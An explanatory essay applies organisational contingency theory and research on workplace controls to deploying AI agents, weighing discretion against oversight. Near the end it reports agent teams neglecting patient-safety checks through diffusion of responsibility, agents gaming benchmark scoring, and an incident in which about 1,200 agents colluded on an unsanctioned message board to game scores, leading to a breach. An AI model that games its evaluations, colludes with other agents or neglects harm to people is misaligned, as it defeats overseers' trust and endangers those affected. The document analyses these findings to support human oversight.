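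Wagner's results make it harder to treat mechanistic and organic management as the only two coherent options. A firm that wants strict written rules for a routine task may not also need a tall hierarchy. But Wagner did not study tasks or performance, so the results cannot show that fit has stopped mattering.

This evidence suggests that structure follows the task to some extent, especially for procedures and hiring, which organisations set centrally. It is much less clear that organisations adjust discretion in the same way.

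### Criticisms of the theory and Donaldson's replies

Even friendly critics have complained that contingency theorists rarely say exactly what they mean by fit, which makes it easy to find some version of it in almost any data. The organisation theorist Lex Donaldson, one of the theory's most persistent defenders, answers this and other objections in *The Contingency Theory of Organizations* (2001). Donaldson defines fit as the level of structure that gives the best performance for a given level of a circumstance such as size or task uncertainty, and misfit as the distance from it. Donaldson also argues that studies tend to underestimate the harm misfit does, because researchers calculate misfit from two imperfect measurements and the errors in both hide part of its effect.

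Another objection is that much of the evidence comes from questionnaires. People who are unhappy at work may describe their tasks, supervisor and satisfaction more negatively, which can make these answers look related when they are not. This objection is fair for the satisfaction results from the employment offices, but weaker for the efficiency results, which came from records and correlated more strongly with misfit.

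Most of the studies also looked at organisations at a single point in time, so if badly matched units are inefficient, the mismatch may have caused the inefficiency, or managers may have reacted to poor results by imposing more rules. Donaldson answers with an account of how organisations lose and regain fit. An organisation that fits its circumstances performs well and often grows or takes on new business. This changes its circumstances while its structure stays the same, so performance declines. When results become bad enough, managers adopt a structure that suits the new circumstances, and performance recovers.

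An insurer might go through this cycle after moving from household claims into factory claims. The old rulebook covers few of the new losses, so a queue builds up, as it did after the storm. Managers may tolerate this while profits from elsewhere are good. Once enough customers leave, they give experienced handlers authority to settle claims themselves. As evidence, Donaldson points to research that followed large companies over many years as they diversified and later reorganised into separate divisions for each line of business. Those histories help show what came first, but they concern the structure of whole corporations, which is rather different from a supervisor's decision about how closely to check one kind of task.

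Donaldson's account is also a reply to John Child, who argued in the 1970s that managers have considerable freedom to choose a structure and may choose one that suits their own interests. Donaldson accepts that managers choose, but thinks that a bad choice lowers performance and that they eventually have to correct it.

Managers may also have good reasons for a structure that doesn't suit the task. *Contingency Fit, Institutional Fit, and Firm Performance*, based on 3,259 respondents from 1,904 companies, compares companies' fit with the task environment and their fit with institutional demands, such as those of regulators. It reports that both helped to explain performance, but that companies that already fully met institutional demands performed slightly worse when they tried to improve their fit with the task environment. If a regulator expects a person to sign off every payment, a firm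 could do worse by dropping the sign-off, even where the task doesn't need it.

If organisations correct their worst misfits, researchers will find few to study. This could explain why so many interaction tests fail, and Drazin and Van de Ven make a similar point about their own data. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a failed test is then only weak evidence against it. A better test is to change how much discretion people have and see whether the effect on performance depends on the task.

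### Giving people more discretion

In *The impact of autonomy and task uncertainty on team performance*, Cordery, Morrison and colleagues (2010) followed 17 wastewater treatment teams through an intervention that gave them more autonomy. They judged performance by the quality of the treated water leaving the plants. The extra autonomy improved performance more where task uncertainty was high.

This is the strongest evidence for matching discretion to the task. Autonomy changed before performance did, and water quality doesn't depend on how the operators feel about their jobs. *Production Uncertainty as a Contextual Moderator of Employee Reactions to Job Design* (Wright and Cordery, 1999), an earlier study of wastewater operators, relied on their feelings. It found that the link between having control over one's job and being satisfied and motivated varied with how often unexpected problems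 came up. The later study's weakness is that it covered only 17 teams in one industry, so a few unusual plants could have a large influence on the result.

UT Austin's *Giving Project Teams More Autonomy Boosts Productivity and Customer Satisfaction* (2022) describes a much larger change at a company with 125,000 software developers. The company's directors let the managers of 146 projects design them as they wanted, while other projects stayed under central control. Bardhan and Ramasubbu tracked 461 projects in all between 2013 and 2018, with performance data from before and after the change. The improvement in productivity and customer satisfaction is good evidence for discretion in software work, but not for fit, which requires discretion to help some tasks more than others.

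Ryu, Neubert and Gonzalez-Mulé (2022), in *Putting the Team in the Driver's Seat*, pooled 69 studies of team autonomy covering about 6,035 teams. Teams with more autonomy handled their tasks better and their members got along better, and both were associated with better performance and more positive attitudes. Autonomy did less to help teams handle routine tasks, and therefore less to improve their performance on them. It helped members get along just as much when tasks were routine.

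This result agrees with the wastewater study and is based on far more teams. It is weaker evidence that autonomy improves performance, however, because managers may give more autonomy to teams that are already doing well. Ryu and colleagues also found that the effect of autonomy did not depend on how much team members relied on one another, so their results do not support Thompson's ideas about interdependence. An earlier meta-analysis of 93 studies, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Relationships Between Team Design Features and Team Performance* (2006), also linked autonomy to higher performance, and the strength of the link varied with the type of task.

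Factors other than the task also affect whether discretion improves performance. Morgeson, Johnson and colleagues followed a redesign that turned traditional work groups into semi-autonomous teams. Effort, use of skills and problem solving improved, but the benefit depended on the organisation around the teams. Haas (2010) argues that for teams doing knowledge-intensive work, the value of autonomy depends on the kind of knowledge involved as well as on the task.

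### Discretion in aid projects and government offices

The largest body of evidence on unpredictable conditions comes from foreign aid. Honig (2019), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, collected ratings of more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies ran in 140 countries. He scored each agency's autonomy by how much political pressure it was under and how willing it was to hand over control. He measured unpredictability with an index of each country's state fragility.

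Projects did worse in less predictable countries, but the decline was much smaller for agencies with more autonomy. Honig's model predicted that projects run by the least autonomous agency would score more than half a point lower on a six-point scale in a country like Nigeria than in a more stable one like Armenia. For the most autonomous agency, the predicted drop was about 0.06 of a point. His explanation resembles Galbraith's. In an unstable country, people on the spot learn things that headquarters can't easily find out or check, such as whether a minister is about to lose his job. They have little reason to gather this information if they aren't allowed to act on it.

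The agencies mostly rated their own projects, and might have rated them generously. Honig dealt with part of this problem by comparing each agency's projects only with one another, so an agency that always gave high marks would not distort the result. The finding also held after he controlled for whether project staff, an internal evaluation unit or an outside contractor did the rating. He found no sign that more autonomous agencies took on a different mix of countries and sectors as conditions became less predictable. But the study covered only nine agencies, which differ in many ways besides autonomy. The comparison also cannot show which agency did better overall in a given country.

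Honig's interviews in South Africa give a better idea of how tight control affected the work. The American and British aid agencies both tried to improve local government there. The American agency needed results it could count, so at first it held training sessions and recorded how many people came. One member of the project team doubted that the training contributed much, because municipal staff often said they had other priorities. The British agency placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they would report on. Its project had modest success, but more than the American one did.

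South Africa was a relatively predictable country by Honig's measure, so he treats it as a hard case for his theory. The case is good evidence that measuring the wrong thing does damage, as Ouchi warned, but it is less useful as evidence that matching discretion to the task improves performance. If discretion works better in predictable countries too, it may just be the better policy for this kind of work.

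*Management, organizational performance, and task clarity* (Rasul 2020) covers more than 3,600 individual tasks in 45 organisations of Ghana's civil service. Individual tasks are closer to what a deployer has to classify. Organisations that gave staff more autonomy completed more of their tasks, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. Monitoring was less negatively associated with completion when it was clear beforehand what a task involved, and autonomy was more positively associated with completion when it was clear afterwards whether the task was complete.

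The finding about autonomy suggests that discretion is compatible with checking results, because people can choose their own methods if someone can tell whether they have finished. But these findings are correlations, and managers may monitor most closely where work is already going badly.

Contingency theory also predicts that rules and close supervision will do better than discretion on routine work, but there is much less evidence for this. In Ryu and colleagues' data, routineness weakened the benefit of autonomy, which does not show that autonomy was harmful. In Ghana, monitoring looked less harmful when tasks were clearer, but Rasul does not report that it helped. These studies mostly measure how much discretion people have, so they provide little evidence about which controls to use instead. A separate meta-analysis of control types addresses that question.

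Close control of routine work may still be worthwhile because it takes few resources or because it prevents rare but serious mistakes. Neither advantage would show up in average performance. The case for close control could also be stronger with AI agents than with people. Some of the benefit people get from autonomy, even in routine jobs, comes from getting along better with their colleagues, and a deployer has no obvious reason to expect the same benefit from an AI agent doing routine work such as sorting invoices.

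## Which kind of control works for which task?

All three kinds of control in Ouchi's matrix tend to go with better performance among human workers. Some evidence suggests that behaviour control (prescribing and watching the steps) helps more with some kinds of work than with others, as contingency theory predicts, but this evidence comes from a few studies that did not measure the conditions Ouchi thought decisive. Researchers also disagree about whether adding a second control strengthens the first or interferes with it, which matters to any deployer that plans to use several at once.

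### Three controls and their correlations with performance

Most of this evidence comes from *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes* (Sihag and Rijsdijk, 2018), a meta-analysis of 108 studies with 120 independent samples and nearly 24,000 observations. Two coders sorted the measures in each study into Ouchi's three kinds of control. A typical survey question for outcome control was whether a client put significant weight on accomplishing project goals. For behaviour control, it might be whether a software project followed documented processes. Measures of clan control covered community feeling within a team, social meetings, and the selection and training of staff.

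Sihag and Rijsdijk found an average correlation with performance of 0.24 for outcome control, 0.26 for behaviour control and 0.32 for clan control. They corrected these figures upwards, from 0.20, 0.22 and 0.26, because imprecise questionnaires make correlations look weaker than they are. Even after the correction, behaviour control accounts for only about 7% of the differences in performance.

The results also varied widely between samples. Sihag and Rijsdijk estimated that the true correlation between behaviour control and performance ranges from about −0.12 to 0.58 depending on the setting, so more control goes with worse performance in some settings. The ranges for the other two kinds of control are at least as wide.

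Most of the studies relied on people's own ratings of performance. Of the 89 outcome-control samples whose performance measure could be classified, only seven used records instead. In those seven, the average correlation between outcome control and performance was 0.14, compared with 0.25 in the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, but seven samples are too few to rule out a real one. For behaviour control, the two averages were almost the same (0.25 and 0.27), which makes that result more trustworthy.

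Good performance might also lead managers to change their controls. Sihag and Rijsdijk think this is unlikely to explain the results, because studies that followed organisations over time found similar correlations. But competent managers may write clear procedures and also do many other things well, and following organisations over time would not separate the effect of the procedures from the effect of those other things.

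Clan control has the highest average, which is surprising because Ouchi recommended it for work that suits neither of the other two controls. This may be partly due to how researchers measured it, since people in a successful team are likely to report more community feeling. The lead also depends on what counts as performance. Clan control had a correlation of 0.54 with outcomes such as job satisfaction and commitment, but 0.31 with efficiency, quality and financial results, where the other two controls each had 0.25.

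### Results by type of task

Sihag and Rijsdijk also compared four types of work. The table gives the average corrected correlation with performance and, in brackets, the number of samples.

| Type of work | Outcome control | Behaviour control | Clan control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-systems development | 0.30 (19) | 0.30 (16) | 0.27 (14) |
| Sales | 0.22 (36) | 0.29 (47) | 0.33 (16) |
| New product development | 0.24 (13) | 0.11 (8) | 0.34 (8) |
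| Human resources | 0.12 (5) | 0.12 (5) | 0.22 (5) |

Only behaviour control differed significantly by task. Sihag and Rijsdijk argue that this is because software development and sales follow identifiable procedures and routine activities, while new product development and human resources are more complex and draw on more varied expertise.

Software development is hardly routine, though. Programmers seldom write the same program twice, and customers change their minds about what they want. The work fits better in Perrow's engineering cell, because programmers have known methods, such as testing, for dealing with exceptions. This reading would suit Ouchi's matrix, which does not depend on how often the work repeats, but such a reading is too easy to find after seeing the result. If behaviour control had done badly in software, a supporter of the theory could have called the work nonroutine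 and explained that result too. To test the matrix, researchers would have to measure how well managers understood the steps of the work and could judge its results, which Sihag and Rijsdijk leave to future studies.

The difference between tasks may also be due to chance. It was the only significant result in 15 tests of whether the context changed a control's correlation with performance. If context never mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one significant result. The human resources figure comes from only five samples, and outcome control's correlation was equally low in them, so the low figure may reflect something about those samples rather than a poor match between the work and behaviour control. For new product development, the eight samples are compatible with anything from a slightly negative correlation to one almost as strong as in software.

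The lack of a significant difference for outcome control also doesn't show that it works equally well everywhere, since its correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.30. Sihag and Rijsdijk's earlier conference version, *The Effectiveness of Organizational Controls* (2017), reported that outcome control was more effective for new products and software than for sales, but that difference was not significant in the final paper. Both versions found that behaviour control was weaker in new product development than in software or sales, so this comparison is the most likely to hold up.

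It is also the one closest to Ouchi's prediction, because nobody can write out the steps to a successful new product. Abernethy and Brownell (1997), in *Management control systems in research and development organizations*, found something similar when they measured the tasks themselves, using Perrow's two questions. Personnel controls, which work through choosing and training staff, contributed most where the task was poorly suited to control through accounting figures. These findings modestly support the claim that procedures lose value when nobody knows the right steps, but they give much less support to using clan control only when the alternatives fail.

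### Whether controls strengthen or replace one another

People often read Ouchi's matrix as advice to pick one control for each task. On this view, controls are substitutes: each makes the others less effective. Rules and shared values both guide people's behaviour, for example, so a firm that has one may gain little by adding the other. Using several controls at once can also signal distrust, and people who feel distrusted may behave worse.

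Other researchers think controls are complements, meaning that each makes the others more effective. For example, a procedure can supply the guidance that a sales target lacks on how to reach it. People who share a firm's values may also be more willing to admit that they skipped a step, which makes the procedure easier to enforce.

Sihag and Rijsdijk conclude that controls are complements. They first estimated each control's direct effect, which is its association with performance when the other two controls are held constant. This was 0.10 for outcome control, 0.10 for behaviour control and about 0.22 for clan control. They then used the correlations between outcome control and the other two, 0.53 and 0.37, to calculate what they call its total effect:

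0.10 + (0.53 × 0.10) + (0.37 × 0.22) ≈ 0.23

Because 0.23 is larger than 0.10, they infer that behaviour and clan control strengthen outcome control.

The sum is always larger than the direct effect when the controls correlate positively with each other and have positive direct effects, because it adds two positive products to the direct effect. The total is close to the plain correlation between outcome control and performance, since it adds back what was removed by holding the other controls constant. It reflects the tendency of organisations with more of one control to have more of the others, which also go with better performance. It does not measure whether two controls work better together than their separate effects would suggest.

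The test can even give the wrong result. Suppose written procedures alone let an insurance team settle ten more claims a week, a weekly target alone does the same, and both together add only fifteen. The two controls are substitutes, because the second adds just five claims when a team already has the first. Now suppose that out of 100 teams, 40 use both, 40 use neither, 10 use only procedures and 10 use only targets. The correlation between the controls is 0.6 and the direct effect of each is 7.5 claims. The total effect is 7.5 + (0.6 × 7.5) = 12 claims, so the controls would count as complements under the test.

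Sihag and Rijsdijk also found that outcome control had a negative direct effect on coordination and the flow of information (−0.15). Adding the indirect effects brought the total to 0.10, and they counted this as another case of controls complementing each other. A simpler interpretation is that organisations that measured results more had slightly worse coordination than others with similar procedures and values.

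They used this method because too few of the original studies had reported interactions between controls. The method came from *Revisiting the Interplay between Contractual and Relational Governance*, a meta-analysis of 149 studies of how contracts and trust work together between organisations.

Masschelein and Moers (2020), in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, explain what a proper test requires. A simplified version of their model is:

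performance = b₁A + b₂B + b₁₂AB

Here A and B are the amounts of two controls, and b₁ and b₂ are what each contributes by itself. The controls are complements if b₁₂ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Researchers can estimate b₁₂ from performance data, or they can check whether firms that use more of A also use more of B, after allowing for circumstances that call for both. For example, a volatile market might lead a firm to adopt two controls that have no influence on each other. Sihag and Rijsdijk allowed only for firm size, so the positive correlations between controls do not pass this second test either.

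In Masschelein and Moers's simulations, estimating b₁₂ from performance data too often detected complements that did not exist. It also missed real ones when most firms had already chosen their controls well, as tests of fit also do.

### Studies that tested combinations directly

*Formal and Informal Control as Complement or Substitute?* (Kreutzer, Cardinal and colleagues, 2016) surveyed executives at 184 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland about teams working on growth, such as entering new markets. Formal control meant monitoring whether teams followed set procedures and met their deadlines, targets and budgets. Informal control meant spoken feedback, praise, and stories about earlier successes and failures. The link between each kind of control and team performance was more positive when there was more of the other kind, and this interaction accounted for another 6% of the differences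 in performance.

The size of the benefit depended on the task. For teams that worked mainly with knowledge their firm already had, an increase of one standard deviation in formal control was associated with a performance rating 0.40 points higher on a seven-point scale when informal control was high. When informal control was low, the same increase made almost no difference (−0.06). For teams that needed a lot of new knowledge, the figures were 0.12 and 0.02, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

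A finer breakdown is harder to reconcile with contingency theory, which predicts that procedures suit familiar work. As the work became more exploratory, formal targets and deadlines became less useful, but formal procedures became, if anything, slightly more useful. This is a reason not to dismiss procedures for novel tasks.

The executives rated both the controls and the results, but the main findings held when Kreutzer and colleagues used ratings from a second manager, which they had for 91 firms. The survey took place only once, so it cannot establish causation. Informal control in this study is also narrower than clan control, because it covers what managers say to a team but not how the firm selects and trains people.

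Results from other direct tests conflict. *Systems Development Ambidexterity* (Tiwana, 2010) examined 120 outsourced software projects and found that informal control strengthened behaviour control but weakened outcome control. *Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process Outsourcing* (Rai, Keil and colleagues, 2012) studied 335 arrangements in which one firm ran business processes for another. It found that elements of the contract and elements of the working relationship, such as trust, substituted for each other in their effect on the client's satisfaction.

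*Talking about Performance or Paying for it?* (Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2021) reports the most convincing test, a field experiment in 224 stores of a retail chain. Some store managers received a bonus for raising profits, which is outcome control. Others regularly met with a supervisor to report what they had done to raise profits, which is closer to behaviour control. A third group had both and a fourth had neither. The meetings alone increased profits by about 7%, while the bonus alone produced no significant gain. When managers had both, the benefit of the meetings disappeared.

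In a summary published by the research institute IZA, the researchers say the meetings worked because managers cared about their reputation, and that pay may have undermined this motive. The experiment covers only one chain and one pair of controls. But the researchers assigned the controls, whereas in all the surveys better managers may have chosen a different combination for themselves.

These studies contradict the general claim that controls are complements, but they don't support the opposite claim either. Bedford (2020), in *Conceptual and empirical issues in understanding management control combinations*, argues that researchers should first explain how one control changes the effect of another. One control might make up for a weakness in the other or bring out a harmful side effect. Two controls can also have separate effects that add up. How they work together therefore depends on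 the particular pair and the problem they are meant to solve.

### What a deployer can infer from human workers

A deployer shouldn't rule out behaviour control just because a task varies. The engineers at the coffee-machine firm, for example, know some steps that make database changes safer, such as trying a change on a copy first. The results for software development are compatible with checking those steps, but don't show that the checks would improve an agent's work by any particular amount, because the results are correlations between human organisations that differed in many other ways.

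Sihag and Rijsdijk attribute much of the benefit of control to motivation, since targets hold people to account and shared values make them want to do well. A deployer cannot assume that these benefits extend to an AI agent, or that an agent will resent being watched. Other benefits transfer more easily because they don't depend on motivation. Procedures contain information about how to do the job, and checks can catch mistakes. Monitoring alone may achieve little. Ravid, White and colleagues found no link between electronic monitoring and better performance when the monitoring had no explicit purpose (*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*).

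But Bedford points out that organisations with complex and risky technology may need controls that would otherwise be redundant. A second check before an agent deletes a table of customer data could be worth having even if it made no difference in a normal year.

The studies are even less helpful for deciding how much oversight to use. Sihag and Rijsdijk acknowledge that their results suggest more control is better, but that at some point the cost and side effects may cancel out the gains. They did not find that point, so the coffee-machine firm cannot use their correlations to choose between auditing twenty invoices a month and two thousand.

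## Whether uncertainty and routineness mean the same for an AI agent

Routineness and task uncertainty depend partly on who does the task, as Galbraith's example of the bridge builders showed, so both can change when an AI agent takes over from a person. An agent's experience is harder to judge than a company's. Its model may have learned from more accounting examples than a bookkeeper could read in a lifetime, yet the agent may not know that a firm's two suppliers called Hartmann are different businesses. So a deployer can't assume that an agent will be reliable at work the staff call routine.

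### Tasks that people find easy

Contingency theorists had little reason to separate routine work from reliable work, since people who have done a job many times usually do it well. AI agents' abilities are more uneven. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures these abilities with time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators time skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and run the agent on the same tasks. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

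*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would probably fail half the tasks that take a person 27 hours. The agent's own working time is usually shorter, since agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. Few deployers could accept that failure rate in live work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

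The time a person needs for a task is also an imperfect guide to how hard an agent will find it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Most of the coffee-machine firm's invoices and refunds would fall in that range, so the firm learns little about the agent's reliability from knowing that refunds take its staff longer. Estimates of how long people take are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely changed their growth rate.

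Reliability also varies between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, including designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, though newer models came much closer to an acceptable standard than those of a year earlier.

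These results partly agree with contingency theory, because work that needs judgement is harder for agents as well as harder to control. But developers have made the most progress on tasks where software can check the answer, since they can then train a model by rewarding correct answers. Such tasks may not be routine, since software can check a mathematical proof even if it is unlike anything people have done before. Some routine work also can't be checked by software, such as a bookkeeper's choice of account for an ambiguous invoice.

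Test scores may also overstate how well agents perform at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark horizons are themselves estimates and some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible for anyone. Even if it exaggerates the gap tenfold, a deployer who relied on the benchmarks would expect agents to manage tasks three or four times as long as they can.

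### Simple tasks that depend on other people

Some of that gap probably comes from what surrounds a task. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) defines technical difficulty as how hard a task is once the worker has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get these from other people. After a merger, for example, someone in human resources may have to determine employees' service dates. Calculating a date is trivial, but the right answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may disagree, some of the information may be confidential, and if there is a deadline, it may matter whom the worker asks first.

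Few tests show how well agents do organisationally difficult work. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118, or 23%, were presented as covering any of six organisational features, such as information spread among several people. Benchmarks that involved authority usually represented it as a written policy, and almost none involved work with colleagues. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so it compares agents to a new hire or freelancer rather than an experienced employee, who would know the background. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. None of this proves that agents are bad at organisationally difficult work, but a deployer can't infer from a high benchmark score that they are good at it.

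At the coffee-machine firm, an invoice for $400 might read only "machine service, as agreed". The bookkeeper remembers that the machine was on show at a trade fair and puts the cost under marketing. The agent has only the words on the invoice, so it records a repair. In Galbraith's terms, the task is more uncertain for the agent because it lacks information the bookkeeper already has. The firm could reduce that uncertainty by giving the agent the sales team's notes. Stricter review would help only if the reviewer also remembered the fair.

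Agents also add uncertainty of their own. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that an agent decides what to do only as it works, and that its explanations can sound convincing without good evidence behind them. Its behaviour may also change between jobs because of a model update, new instructions, extra tools or stored memories. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, add that agents have limited consistency in their assigned roles over long exchanges, which standard theories of organisation design do not account for. Both papers are conceptual, so they don't show how often such changes matter. Still, an agent's work on invoices could suddenly become less predictable even if the invoices stayed the same.

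### One mistake across thousands of cases

Ten copies of an agent run on the same model with the same instructions, so if one gets a case wrong, the others are likely to get it wrong too. Human bookkeepers make different mistakes from one another, and each can make only a limited number in a day. Both groups can have the same average error rate despite this difference.

Suppose the coffee-machine firm's 6,000 monthly invoices have an error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, the firm can expect about 60 a month, and between 45 and 75 in about 19 months out of 20. Now suppose the invoices come in 100 kinds, with 60 of each, and every month the agent has a 1% chance of misreading each kind, and so getting all 60 of those invoices wrong. The average is still 60 errors a month, but 37% of months would have no errors and 26% would have at least 120. The firm could therefore learn much less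 about the agent from a month without errors than it could about a team of bookkeepers. However, once somebody finds one of the agent's errors, the rest are easy to find, and correcting a single instruction may prevent them in future.

Linked errors also make a second check less valuable. If two people each miss 10% of errors, independently of each other, together they miss only 1%. Two copies of a model with the same blind spots could miss the full 10%.

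Direct evidence on how often agents repeat each other's errors is scarce, but METR's repeated runs give some indication. An agent running on GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if each run had been an independent coin toss, the agent would have failed all six on fewer than 2% of tasks. However, these results cover repeated attempts at the same task, not the same mistake on different tasks, and six equally skilled people might also all fail the hardest tasks.

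Human errors aren't fully independent either, since a badly written manual can mislead a whole department. But the difference affects how a deployer should apply Thompson's ideas about interdependence. Refund requests look like the bank branches in his example of pooled interdependence, because nobody needs to settle one before starting the next. When people handle the requests, a mistake on one mostly affects only that request. When an agent handles them, they all also depend on one model's reading of the policy.

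### Colleagues who do not check each other

Organisations are safer partly because colleagues notice each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do the same. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested each program on another 100, including 28 with sepsis.

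The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 a patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even treating only 27 patients, all with sepsis, would have cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other, knowing that a missed case was fatal.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project-manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The coding agents could not message each other, and all nine agents ran on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

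Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance keeping out misinformation against attracting readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse than single agents. A deployer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

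Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's did. After the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the estimated difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

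The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. The explanation also worked less well for the news program, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

The attempted remedies are more useful to a deployer. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and one coder took responsibility for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. Even with this remedy, teams running on one model were still 8 points behind a single agent on the news task.

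Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager also failed on the sepsis task. This result is a problem for Galbraith's account, in which workers notice a case the rules don't cover and pass it up the hierarchy. An agent that builds one part and never runs the whole program may have nothing to report.

The study did not include human teams, so it can't show that people would have done better. Burns and Stalker's design engineer described a similar problem with faults that were nobody's job. The teams that missed more sepsis cases also spent less, so the misses were partly a choice between conflicting goals. Still, the results are good evidence that adding copies of an agent does not by itself add the checks a deployer might expect from colleagues.

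Agents can also cooperate in unwanted ways. Barres and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scoring, which led to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Testing, recording and pausing an agent

In some ways, contingency theory fits AI agents better than it fits people. METR and Srinivasan and colleagues were able to have agents repeat a job many times with no memory of earlier attempts, which no employee can do. A deployer can therefore measure how reliable an agent is at a task instead of inferring it from how routine the task looks. The coffee-machine firm could give its agent last year's invoices, which the bookkeepers have already assigned, and count the errors of each kind.

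The firm could also change one instruction or add one check and run the same invoices again. Most research on human organisations could not separate the effect of a control from the habits of the managers who chose it, but a deployer can assign the controls itself and compare the results.

Testing takes effort, however. METR's evaluation of one model involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory take a day but usually take at least one or two weeks, because equipment breaks down and reviewers have to check whether the agent gamed the scoring. The results also go out of date if the developer updates the model. And a test on old invoices leaves out the conversations that made some of them easy for the bookkeepers.

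Software can record every command an agent runs and every message it sends, whereas a supervisor sees only part of an employee's day. Thompson expected people with discretion to hide evidence of failure, which is harder when software keeps the record. This record is more reliable than the agent's written reasoning, which may omit what led to a decision.

An agent can also stop before a risky step and wait for hours without being paid or losing its place. The wait is still a problem if a customer needs an answer or the database changes in the meantime. But a deployer can require an agent to pause at a particular step more easily than it can train every employee to stop there.

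### Why the theory and safety practice seem to disagree

Contingency theorists recommend more discretion for uncertain work, while AI safety guidance recommends more oversight. The coffee-machine firm would loosen its control over database changes if it followed the theorists and tighten it if it followed the safety guidance. Which advice is better depends on whether the theorists' reasons for discretion also apply to agents.

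The idea that people doing uncertain work know things their managers do not is partly true of agents. After searching the database, an agent may know better than the engineer which tables refer to a customer's record. But it may not know that the finance team copies one of those tables into a spreadsheet every Friday, because nobody wrote that down.

An employee who has discretion also usually understands why the work matters. Baum and colleagues point out that people learn this through training and working life, and that a manager can check their understanding in conversation. Neither the learning nor the check is reliable with an AI agent. Their example is a self-driving car that responds perfectly to every reason to brake or merge but ignores its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Better knowledge of the details is therefore a weaker reason to trust an agent's judgement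 than to trust a person's.

The argument that nobody can write the right steps in advance is about the task, so it applies equally to agents. The engineers can't list the commands for a database change they have never made before, but they can list results they will not accept, such as lost orders, and require a test on a copy. The argument therefore supports letting the agent choose its steps, but not letting it run them on live data without a check.

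Overload is, if anything, a bigger problem with agents, because they produce more work for supervisors to read. Galbraith's answer was to move decisions down to the workers. A deployer has other options. Software can check every action against a simple rule, and the agent can wait while a person reviews the few actions the rule doesn't clear. Overload is therefore a good reason for people to check selectively, but not to stop checking.

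These reasons support freedom to choose a method much more strongly than freedom from oversight, which the theorists rarely argued for. Where managers could not prescribe the steps, Ouchi expected them to measure results or to choose and train people carefully. The theory conflicts with safety practice mainly where a mistake would do lasting harm, a case most of the theory does not cover.

### Freedom over method, human authority over consequences

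One possible compromise would let the agent decide how to do a task while people keep authority over its consequences. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes roughly this arrangement in the company's own research. Agents carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People choose what to work on, judge which results are worth following up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

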